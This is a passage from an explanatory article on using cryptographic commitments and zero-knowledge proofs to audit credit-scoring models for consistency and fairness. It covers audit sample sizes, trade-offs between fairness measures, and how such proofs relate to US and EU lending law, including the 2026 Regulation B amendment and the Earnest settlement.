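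One application had an absurd ratio of loan size to home value, probably a placeholder code, and the proof for its batch failed repeatedly. Uddin and colleagues then limited every feature to the range between the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles of the training data. This changed the fitted model, and its fairness gap on the held-out records fell from 9.11 to 6.53 points. The data-cleaning rule changed the fairness result about nine times as much as sampling did. The lender should have to publish such rules before the audit, because otherwise it could choose the one that gives the smallest gap. Uddin and colleagues have not yet tested whether their own rule distorts the comparison between groups.

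The team built and tested the batch proofs on public data with a model they had trained themselves. Three parts that a real audit would need exist only as designs:

- An independent commitment to the model. The weights are built into the circuit, and in a test, a proof made with one model failed against the verification key of a retrained one. An examiner can therefore tell the two apart, but has no separate commitment to compare with the string in applicants' proofs.
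- Unpredictable sampling. In place of the fixed string mentioned earlier, the full design uses public random numbers that the examiner signs. The examination dates also have to be fixed in advance, because an examiner who wanted to help a bank could otherwise wait for a number that selects a favourable sample.
- A prior commitment to the full loan records, so that the bank can't remove awkward cases before the draw. The experiments drew from a file on the researchers' own computer.

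The paper also lists nine supervisory requirements that proofs like these might support or record. Uddin and colleagues demonstrated a measure for two of them, fair lending and comparing predictions with outcomes, as well as the data-cleaning rule.

### When the lender knows the test

An auditor measures a model's fairness or accuracy on a set of data called the audit set, and a proof about that set covers only the records in it. Luck and colleagues showed that a provider who knows the audit set beforehand can pass the audit with a model that performs badly on fresh data from the same population. The cryptography still works as designed, and the certified figure is correct for the audit set.

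Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly exposed. Three of the six were clearly vulnerable, including Confidential-PROFITT. The papers describing the other three don't specify when the provider sees the audit set, but they suggest using public data, which any provider could study in advance. FairProof avoids the problem because it has no audit set.

The remedy is to change the order of events:

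1. The lender commits to its model and publishes com.
2. The auditor then draws n fresh records at random from the population of interest and sends them to the lender.
3. The lender proves in zero knowledge that the model inside com meets the limit on those records.

Because the model is fixed before anyone draws the records, the lender can't have tailored the model to them. The commitment is binding, so the lender can't swap models between the second step and the third. Luck and colleagues prove that this order of steps is secure with any suitable commitment scheme and proof system, so a lender could use it with the existing proofs of accuracy for decision trees.

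The auditor can use each set of records only once, because the lender sees them during the audit and could tune its next model to them. The auditor should also log every attempt. If an unacceptable model has a 0.07% chance of passing one audit, a lender that makes 100 unlogged attempts has about a 7% chance of passing at least once.

### How many records the auditor needs

The model's error rate on a sample can still differ by chance from its error rate in the population. Let ℓ be the error rate in the population and ℓ̂ the error rate on n independently drawn records. The auditor needs to know how likely ℓ and ℓ̂ are to differ by δ or more.

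Give each record a value Xᵢ of 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 if it doesn't. For any positive number λ, the sample rate exceeds the true rate by at least δ exactly when

e^(λ Σ(Xᵢ − ℓ)) ≥ e^(λnδ)

A quantity that is never negative has at most a probability m/a of reaching a, where m is its average. The records are independent, so the average of the left side is the product of n identical averages, one for each record. Each of these is at most e^(λ²/8), a standard result for quantities confined to an interval of length 1. Together these facts give

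P(ℓ̂ − ℓ ≥ δ) ≤ e^(nλ²/8 − λnδ)

The right side is smallest when λ = 4δ, where it equals e^(−2nδ²). The same argument covers a sample rate that is too low, and adding the two probabilities gives Hoeffding's inequality:

P(|ℓ̂ − ℓ| ≥ δ) ≤ 2e^(−2nδ²)

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.02, the exponent is −2 × 10,000 × 0.0004 = −8, and 2e^(−8) is about 0.0007. The sample error rate therefore has at most a 0.07% chance of being wrong by 2 percentage points or more. Halving δ to 1 percentage point with the same confidence requires four times as many records, or 40,000.

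The parity gap needs more data because it compares two rates, each of which can be wrong. If each group's rate is within δ of the truth, the gap is within 2δ. The probability of failure is at most

4e^(−2mδ²)

where m is the number of records in the smaller group. With δ = 0.02 and 10,000 records in each group, this is about 0.0013. If the auditor sampled everyone at random and the smaller group made up 18.8% of applicants, as in the mortgage sample, reaching 10,000 would take about 53,000 records. Drawing separately from each group reduces the total to 20,000.

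Proving about 20,000 results from a small model is easy. At the speed of ZK-SR117, 20 batches of 1,024 would take about 80 seconds. Collecting 20,000 fresh and genuine applications is likely to be much harder.

### What passing the audit guarantees

Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5% and uses 10,000 records. Luck and colleagues set the pass mark at 5% + δ, which is 7% here, to avoid failing good models by chance. A model with a true error rate of 5% or less then has at least a 99.93% chance of passing, and a model with a true rate above 9% has at most a 0.07% chance. Models between 5% and 9% may pass or fail.

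An accepted audit is therefore strong evidence that the true error rate is no more than 9%. It doesn't mean that this model has a 99.93% chance of meeting the limit, because that chance also depends on how many bad models lenders submit.

For the parity gap, the allowance is twice as wide. With a limit of 5 points and δ = 0.02, the pass mark is 9 points and the guarantee is 13 points. Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it makes no assumptions about the approval rates. With 10,000 records in each group, it allows for a sampling error of 4 points in the gap, compared with about 2.3 points under the usual bell-curve approximation at the same level of confidence.

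Uddin and colleagues take the bell-curve approach. Their rule flags a model only if its measured gap exceeds the limit by more than chance would plausibly explain. In simulations with a limit of 5 points and 32,768 records, the rule flagged a model with a true gap of 7 points 88.7% of the time and one with a gap of 10 points almost always. With 1,024 records, it flagged the model with the 7-point gap only 12.8% of the time.

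Under this rule, a lender with an excessive gap benefits from a small sample, because uncertainty counts in the lender's favor. An auditor could reverse this by certifying a model only if its measured gap plus the margin for chance is below the limit. With 32,768 records, the lender would need a measured gap of about 4 points or less. With 1,024, the margin alone would exceed 5 points, so no lender could pass and every lender would want a larger sample. The second rule is better for a certificate that applicants are meant to rely on.

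Both rules describe only the population from which the auditor drew the records, and a lender's applicants change. Suppose a lender approves 80% of people with detailed credit files and 40% of people with thin ones, and half of each group has a detailed file. The approval rate is 60% in both groups. The lender then advertises in a new area, and the share of group B's applicants with detailed files falls to 25%. Group B's approval rate drops to

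(0.25 × 80%) + (0.75 × 40%) = 50%

The gap is now 10 points, although the lender hasn't changed the model and its certificate is still valid for the old population. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*, a paper on OATH, makes the same objection to certificates based on a fixed dataset. OATH instead measures the gap on the lender's actual applicants. A lender with a complete public log could take this measurement every quarter. But it would discover the new gap only after deciding those applications, so the audit before launch is still worthwhile.

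### Choosing what to certify

A model can pass one reasonable test of fairness and fail another. Let p be the share of a group who would repay, T the approval rate among those people, and F the approval rate among those who wouldn't repay. The group's overall approval rate is

pT + (1 − p)F

If T and F are the same for both groups, so that the model has equal error rates, subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's gives

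gap = (p for group A − p for group B) × (T − F)

The gap is zero only if both groups repay at the same rate, or if T equals F, meaning the model doesn't distinguish good borrowers from bad ones. A useful model therefore can't have both equal error rates and equal approval rates when repayment rates differ.

This is why the earlier OATH example, in which 90% of men and 80% of women would repay, had a 5-point gap. Among its approved applicants, 96% of the men and 91% of the women repay, so the model also fails a test that requires approved men and women to repay at the same rate.

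Tested models show the same conflict. One of the logistic regressions in *FairZK* predicts high incomes from census data. Its parity gap between men and women is 7.4 points, but the gap among people who actually have high incomes is 1.8 points. With a limit of 5 points, the owner could truthfully prove that the model passes the second test without mentioning the first.

The certified gap also depends on which groups are compared. ZK-SR117 compares white applicants with all nonwhite applicants as a single group. If a lender approved 60% of white applicants, 50% of one minority and 70% of another minority with the same number of applicants, the certified gap would be zero.

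Some fairness measures need data that a lender doesn't have. Measuring the gap in approval rates between groups requires only the applications, the decisions and each applicant's group, but checking whether error rates are equal also requires knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid.

Mathematics can't determine the right limit either, because how much accuracy to give up for a smaller parity gap is a judgement about the interests of borrowers and lenders. In the *FairZK* tests on income data, reducing the gap from 19.2 to 4.8 points lowered accuracy from 83.2% to 78.8%. On the German credit data, reducing it from 10.2 to 2.1 points lowered accuracy only from 76.3% to 75.0%. Uddin and colleagues warn that a loose limit would provide "cryptographically-verified false assurance".

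The lender shouldn't make these choices alone, and nobody should make them after seeing the results. A regulator could publish the measure, the groups, the limit, the population, the sample size and the data-cleaning rules before the lender commits to its model. The circuit can then enforce them exactly, and people who disagree can at least see what was chosen.

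## What lending law requires beyond consistency

A lender can prove that one committed function decided every application, certify a small parity gap, and still break the law. The main US and European lending rules forbid certain grounds for a decision and require explanations, records and sometimes a human reviewer, but they contain no general duty to use the same model for everyone. A proof of uniformity is useful as evidence of whether the lender followed these rules, but it doesn't satisfy any of them on its own.

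### A protected trait inside the committed model

The main US statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. Since Congress widened it in 1976, it has forbidden lenders to discriminate on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people who receive public assistance or who have exercised their rights under consumer credit law. Regulation B implements the Act, and the latest amendment to the regulation is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

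If a woman alleges that the lender scored her with the −4 model and men with the −5 model, she is claiming disparate treatment. A good answer is a valid proof that her result came from the model in the commitment everyone else checked. If she alleges that the lender does this to women generally, the lender also needs proofs for a complete log. If staff made the final decision by hand, as the CFPB found at Citibank, a proof covering only the model is irrelevant to the claim.

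The official commentary on Regulation B allows scoring systems to use only one protected characteristic, age, as a variable. If the lender that required 620 points from group A and 660 from group B had defined the groups by race, each valid proof would confirm that the lender had applied an unlawful rule. Otherwise, the same comment comes close to treating consistency as enough. It says that scoring systems generally avoid disparate treatment because they treat applicants objectively, and that the danger lies in individual discretion used alongside the score.

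A proof comes closest to satisfying a legal duty when its circuit is public and has no input for race or sex, because the law bans these variables and the circuit fixes which inputs the model can use. A circuit could also check part of the rule on age. Regulation B does not allow a scoring system to give applicants aged 62 or over a less favourable value than the most favoured younger group. If the secret table gives 2 points to applicants aged 30 to 61 and fewer to anyone younger, the circuit only has to check that those aged 62 or over get at least 2.

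A system that uses age must also be statistically sound. The lender has to revalidate it periodically and adjust it once it stops predicting risk. A lender that applied the same committed model for ten years without revalidating it would be consistent but could still violate this rule.

Under the 2026 commentary, a neutral criterion counts as disparate treatment if it works as a proxy for a protected trait and the lender designed or applied it intending to help or harm a group. The 40-point deduction for certain postcodes would be unlawful if the lender chose the postcodes for their racial make-up. A proof can't reveal why the lender chose them, but the commitment still helps anyone challenging the lender. If a court orders the lender to open it, the court gets the rule as it stood on the date of the decision and can compare it with the lender's emails from that time.

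With machine learning, there may be no discriminatory intent to find, because training can produce a proxy for a protected trait without anyone intending it. Many opponents of the amendment told the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that automated models were one reason to keep liability for discriminatory effects. The Bureau replied that such liability could burden developers and make it harder to use AI to extend credit to more people, and that the statute required the amendment in any case.

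### Separate cutoffs that narrow a gap

Under OATH's separate cutoffs, 10 for men and 8 for women in the earlier example, Ben's score of 9 would have got him the card if he were a woman. This gives him a straightforward claim of disparate treatment. The statute protects men as well as women, and it has no general exception for lenders that are trying to reduce a disparity. An OATH certificate would make his case easier to prove, because it confirms that the lender's cutoff depends on the applicant's group.

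The statute has one narrow exception for special purpose credit programmes, which lend to people who would otherwise have trouble getting credit. Until 2026 a for-profit lender could limit such a programme to members of one race or sex if it had a written plan justifying this. Under the amended rule, for-profit programmes may not use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. They may use other protected traits only if they have evidence for each borrower that, without the programme, the trait would have kept that person from getting the loan.

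Federal agencies have also withdrawn their earlier encouragement. Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* reports that the CFPB ended a 2020 advisory on how to set up these programmes. *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* (Volkova, 2026) reports that in August seven agencies rescinded guidance from 2022. Programmes run by nonprofits or authorised by law keep their own exceptions, but an ordinary card issuer can't use those exceptions to justify group cutoffs.

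Even measuring a gap between groups, which is different from setting cutoffs by group, carries some legal uncertainty. Outside mortgage lending, a lender usually has to estimate applicants' race, for instance from surnames and addresses. Several commenters asked the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to confirm that lenders may keep doing this to check their compliance. The Bureau declined, saying that the guidance needed would be too detailed for a regulation. It kept a provision that lets lenders collect otherwise forbidden information for a self-test, as long as they don't use it to evaluate applications.

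### Disparate impact after the 2026 amendment

For almost 50 years, Regulation B also recognised disparate impact, under the name "effects test". A lender whose practice disproportionately burdened a protected group had a defence if the practice met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less disparate means.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published its amendment on 22 April 2026, after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of which opposed it. Since 21 July 2026, section 1002.6(a) has stated that the Act does not provide for the effects test.

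The Bureau's argument is based on the statute's wording. The Supreme Court has found disparate-impact liability in statutes that refer to the consequences of an act, such as the employment laws, which cover acts that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such phrase. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) counters that Congress modelled the statute on *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the employment case that established the effects test. In its report on the 1976 law, the Senate told courts to use that case as a guide.

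The hardest precedent for the Bureau is *Inclusive Communities* (2015), in which the Supreme Court read the Fair Housing Act to cover disparate impact. The part of the Act that covers mortgage lending forbids discrimination "because of race" without mentioning effects. The Bureau distinguishes the credit statute by pointing to the housing law's exemption for property appraisers, which would have no purpose if that law reached only intentional discrimination. The difference in the text is real, but the Court also relied on having read similar words to cover disparate impact before, and that reason applies to credit as well.

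The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have accepted such claims with little analysis, and two others have assumed without deciding that they exist. Since 2024, judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the Bureau, which seems right.

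Plaintiffs in two lawsuits have asked courts to strike down the amendment. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in Washington, D.C., but did not seek temporary relief, so its suit did not stop the amendment from taking effect. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. Law360 also covers the second suit in *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

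Berry (2026) reported on 7 August in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing disparate impact claims under federal antidiscrimination law. That decision doesn't bind private plaintiffs or states.

The remaining legal requirements depend on the type of loan. For mortgages, home-equity loans and home-improvement loans, borrowers can still bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on such claims, but the 2015 ruling interprets the statute itself, so it would still apply after a repeal.

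For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, state law is the surer route to a disparate-impact claim. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there, and Maryland added a discriminatory-effects provision to its fair housing law in May 2026. The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block New Jersey's new rule (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

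On 3 September, Place (2026) reported in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* that California legislators had passed a bill that would let the state step up enforcement of antidiscrimination law in lending and housing. The governor could still veto it.

The April amendment also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying. The ban now covers only words and images, and no longer covers practices such as sending people of colour to a different office to apply. A uniformity proof was never relevant to this ban, because the proof covers only people who applied.

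### What a proof contributes to an impact claim

In a disparate impact case, the plaintiff must first identify a policy and show that it caused the disparity. A uniformity proof can make this easier. If 60 loan officers each use their own judgement, a lender can argue that no single policy explains the disparity. A lender that has publicly proved that one function produced every result can't make that argument, and the proof also makes it easier for borrowers to sue together as a class. Lenders have reason to weigh this before publishing such proofs.

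A certified parity gap is also evidence about whether there is a disparity between two groups. A plaintiff will struggle to show one if the lender's certificate shows a gap of 1 point, but can use the certificate as statistical evidence if the gap is 15 points.

The lender then has to show a business need, for example that the model predicts default. It could support this with a proof of the model's accuracy on fresh records. A proof of uniformity doesn't help, because a lender can apply a useless variable as consistently as a useful one.

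### Less discriminatory alternatives

Even a policy that meets a real business need can be unlawful if another policy would meet that need equally well with less disparity. Suppose the committed model has a gap of 15 points and scores 0.80 on the accuracy measure that Blattner and Nelson used. An analyst removes two variables, retrains the model, and gets a gap of 9 points with an accuracy of 0.798. The lender may then be liable for keeping the first model. Its proofs cover only that model, so they don't show whether a less disparate alternative was available.

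An analyst typically searches for alternatives by training many versions of a model with different variables, settings or training records, and comparing their accuracy and disparity. CFPB examiners looked for alternatives to the credit card models discussed at the start.

A lender could document its own search by committing to every version it tried and proving the gap and accuracy of each on the same audit set. The proofs would be sound, but they couldn't show that the lender had searched seriously, because it could have trained 50 versions that it expected to be worse. A finite search also can't show that no better model exists.

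Letting an outsider choose what to try would be more convincing. A regulator could specify a procedure, such as removing two named variables and retraining, and the lender would run it on its committed training data and prove that it had done so. The regulator would learn the new gap and accuracy without seeing any borrower's records. Few lenders would volunteer, since the result might be evidence against them, so a court or regulator would probably have to order the test.

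The law doesn't specify how much accuracy a lender must give up. On the German credit data mentioned earlier, a model with a much smaller gap was 1.3 points less accurate. A plaintiff would argue that the fairer model is equally good in practice. The lender would reply that lower accuracy means more bad loans, and a court would have to decide.

The search may also carry legal risk. Romero reports the Mortgage Bankers Association's argument that New Jersey's rule forces lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is similarly worried about lenders that adjust their policies to balance outcomes by race. Choosing between two models that don't take race as an input differs from setting separate cutoffs for each group. Changing only an applicant's recorded race would leave her result the same under either model, whereas Ben's result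 under the separate cutoffs would change with his sex. But the lender would still be choosing between the models partly because of their racial outcomes, and courts have not settled whether it may.

### Earnest Operations

A lender can apply the same rules to everyone and still face allegations of discrimination, as a July 2025 settlement illustrates. Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans, agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million and change its practices, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The allegations below come from the settlement document, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Earnest denied them, and no court ruled on them.

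Two of the allegations concern fixed rules. Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model gave each applicant a subscore based on the average default rate of borrowers from the applicant's college. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically refused anyone who was neither a citizen nor a green card holder, without assessing whether they could repay.

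Earnest could have committed to both rules and proved that it applied them to every applicant. The proofs would have helped the state by confirming which rules produced the results. But a public list of inputs would not have exposed the problem, because neither rule takes race or national origin as an input. Exposing it required comparing outcomes for different groups, and the state alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact.

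Other allegations concern inconsistency. Until 2018, underwriters could in practice override the model's recommendation on approval and price, although written policy required a senior officer or committee to agree. An appendix listed five pages of factors to consider without explaining how to weigh them. An underwriter could give someone at a top law firm a discount that the model's score didn't support. Some applicants with similar finances got different results. A proof covering the overrides, with a logged reason for each, would have addressed this directly.

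According to the state, Earnest later designed a model at least partly to replicate the earlier decisions. If so, it replaced inconsistent judgement with a uniform model that had learned from that judgement. Earnest could have produced a valid proof for every decision the later model made.

The state alleged that using the college default rate had a disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and was an unfair practice under the Massachusetts consumer protection statute. Under the CFPB's 2026 reading, the Act no longer covers disparate impact claims, but the unfair practice claim doesn't depend on Regulation B. The claim about immigration status was more open to dispute even in 2025, because Regulation B lets lenders consider that status when they assess their ability to collect a debt.

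The settlement requires Earnest to keep an inventory of its models, with their parameters, their training and test data, and the dates each was in use. For every application, Earnest must record the inputs, the model's prediction and how it used that prediction. A public commitment to each model on its first day of use would make this inventory much harder to rewrite, but the settlement doesn't require one. It relies on records, annual tests and reports, and gives the attorney general access to the underlying data on request.

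### Specific reasons for a refusal

A lender that refuses an applicant must tell her the specific, principal reasons, generally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. NCLC notes that the 2026 amendment left this duty, in section 1002.9, unchanged. An ordinary uniformity proof doesn't cover this duty because it establishes only the result, not the reasons for it.

At Earnest, staff chose the reasons given in notices of manual refusals from a drop-down menu, which at times left out some of the educational variables that had lowered people's scores. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that staff picked another reason when the real one was missing. A refusal could therefore have followed the model exactly while the notice gave a false explanation.

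A lender can include the reasons for a denial in the proof by committing to the method that selects them. The official commentary accepts several methods for scoring systems. For example, the lender may compare the applicant with people who barely passed, or with all applicants, and report the factors on which she scored furthest below that group.

These methods can disagree. Ben has an income band of 4, a debt band of 3 and one year in his job, so he scores 16 − 9 + 2 = 9. Suppose applicants who barely pass average 5, 4 and 1, for a score of 20 − 12 + 2 = 10, and all applicants average 4, 2 and 3, for a score of 16 − 6 + 6 = 16. Compared with those who barely pass, Ben is 4 points behind on income and behind on nothing else, so his notice would give low income as the reason. Compared with all applicants, he is 4 points behind on length of employment, 3 points behind on debt and level on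 income.

If the lender commits in advance to one method for choosing reasons, it can't pick whichever reasons sound best for each applicant. The circuit outputs the reason codes along with the result, and Ben can compare them with his notice. A person still has to judge whether the notice's wording is specific enough to be useful to Ben.

### Records and bank guidance

The amendment also left Regulation B's record-keeping rule in place. A commitment can show that the records a lender produces later are the ones it had at the time, but the lender must still keep those records, because nobody can recover an application from its hash.

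The 25-month retention period may be too short for a lender that wants to use its proofs as a defence, because a borrower has five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender that has deleted the model file and the random string by the time it is sued can't open its commitment in court. Earnest must keep its records for four years, which is still a year too short to cover the whole period.

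Banks also follow supervisory guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from a wrong or misused model. ZK-SR117 takes its name and its list of requirements from SR 11-7, a 2011 Federal Reserve letter. The Federal Reserve replaced that letter with new guidance in April 2026, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its counterpart as Bulletin 2026-13. The change doesn't affect the cryptography, but anyone using ZK-SR117 would have to match its nine requirements to the new guidance.

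Guidance of this kind focuses on whether a model is sound, whether the bank has tested it and whether someone independent has challenged it. It has never called for proofs of uniformity. A commitment adds evidence that the bank used the same model it tested.

That evidence could be most useful for models that a bank buys. In an opinion article, *Your AI Vendor Can Be Wrong, Regulators Will Still Look at You*, Barilone (2026) argues that the OCC's bulletin requires mortgage servicers to do more to validate a vendor's model. A vendor that won't reveal its weights could commit to them and prove to the lender that they produced each score. The lender would then know that the vendor hadn't replaced the model since the validation.

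### Explanation and human review in Europe

European law differs most in what it requires lenders to explain and in the role it gives to human decision-makers. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. The main exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

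On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union applied Article 22 of the GDPR to SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how the bureau had scored her. The Court ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so the bureau can't avoid Article 22 by leaving the final refusal to the lender. A lender's cryptographic commitment may therefore not cover the decision that matters legally, in which case the bureau would need a commitment and proofs of its own.

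The Court ruled on explanations on 27 February 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be.

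A lender can prove an explanation of that last kind. The lender tells Ben that he would have got the card with an income band of 5 instead of 4, all else equal. It then proves, against the same commitment, that the model refuses (4, 3, 1) and approves (5, 3, 1), so Ben knows that the explanation describes the model that refused him. Each explanation also reveals a little about the secret weights, so the lender would have to limit how many it provides.

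Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a company that considers its method a trade secret must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests case by case. National law can't automatically exclude access when a trade secret is involved. A zero-knowledge proof therefore doesn't entitle a lender to withhold its model from a judge, but the judge can use the commitment to confirm that the file the lender submits is the model it used.

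The right to human review conflicts with strict uniformity. A lender that banned all overrides to simplify its proofs would breach Article 22 of the GDPR if nobody could then change a result. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies through national laws from 20 November 2026, also gives consumers a right to an explanation and a human review when a credit assessment involves automated processing. A European lender would need to commit to a function that permits human intervention and log each intervention, as described earlier for overrides.

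The AI Act of 2024 classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Their providers must manage risks, examine training data for bias, write technical documentation, and design the systems to keep logs and allow human oversight. Lenders that use them must assess their effects on fundamental rights. The Act does not require commitments or proofs, which would support the logs and documentation but not replace the other duties.

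The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring. The postponement takes effect only once the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

### Using the proof as evidence

No US or EU regulator appears to accept a zero-knowledge proof as compliance with a lending duty. The 2026 text of Regulation B and the Earnest settlement don't mention such proofs, and ZK-SR117 is a research design tested on public data.

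A US court could still admit one as evidence. Since 2017, the Federal Rules of Evidence have let a qualified person certify a copy of an electronic file by comparing its hash with the original's. Opening a commitment in court, as described earlier for sealed copies, uses the same idea. The judge could order both sides to keep the model confidential.

An expert would have to satisfy the judge that the zero-knowledge proof method is reliable and that the circuit matches the lender's decision function. In a lawsuit over a few refusals, opening the commitment is likely to be simpler and more persuasive. The proof is more useful before a dispute, when no court has ordered the lender to open anything, and in cases with too many decisions to rerun one by one in court.

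| Duty | Legal source and date | What a uniformity proof contributes |
|---|---|---|
| No different treatment because of a protected trait | Equal Credit Opportunity Act; Regulation B as amended from 21 July 2026 | Evidence against a claim of secret model switching. A public circuit can show that race and sex are not inputs. No evidence about intent. |
| No separate cutoffs by race or sex | Same | No defence. The proof would document the violation. |
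| No discouragement of applicants | Same | Irrelevant |
| No unjustified disparate impact in housing credit | Fair Housing Act; Supreme Court ruling of 2015 | Evidence of which policy produced the results, which may help the plaintiff |
| No unjustified disparate impact in other credit | State laws; the federal position is in litigation | Same |
| No equally good, less discriminatory alternative | Part of the disparate impact test | Irrelevant, because the claim concerns other models |
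| Specific reasons for refusal | Regulation B, section 1002.9 | Evidence, if the committed function also selects the reasons |
| Record retention | Regulation B, section 1002.12: 25 months, or generally 12 for business credit | Evidence that records are unaltered, but no substitute for them |
| Sound management of models | Federal Reserve guidance of April 2026; OCC Bulletin 2026-13 | Evidence that the tested model is the one in use |
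| EU explanation and human review | GDPR, in force since 2018; rulings of 2023 and 2025; Consumer Credit Directive from 20 November 2026 | Evidence that an explanation describes the model actually used. No substitute for a reviewer. |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | AI Act: 2 August 2026, with a proposed delay to 2 December 2027 at the latest | Support for logs and documentation only |
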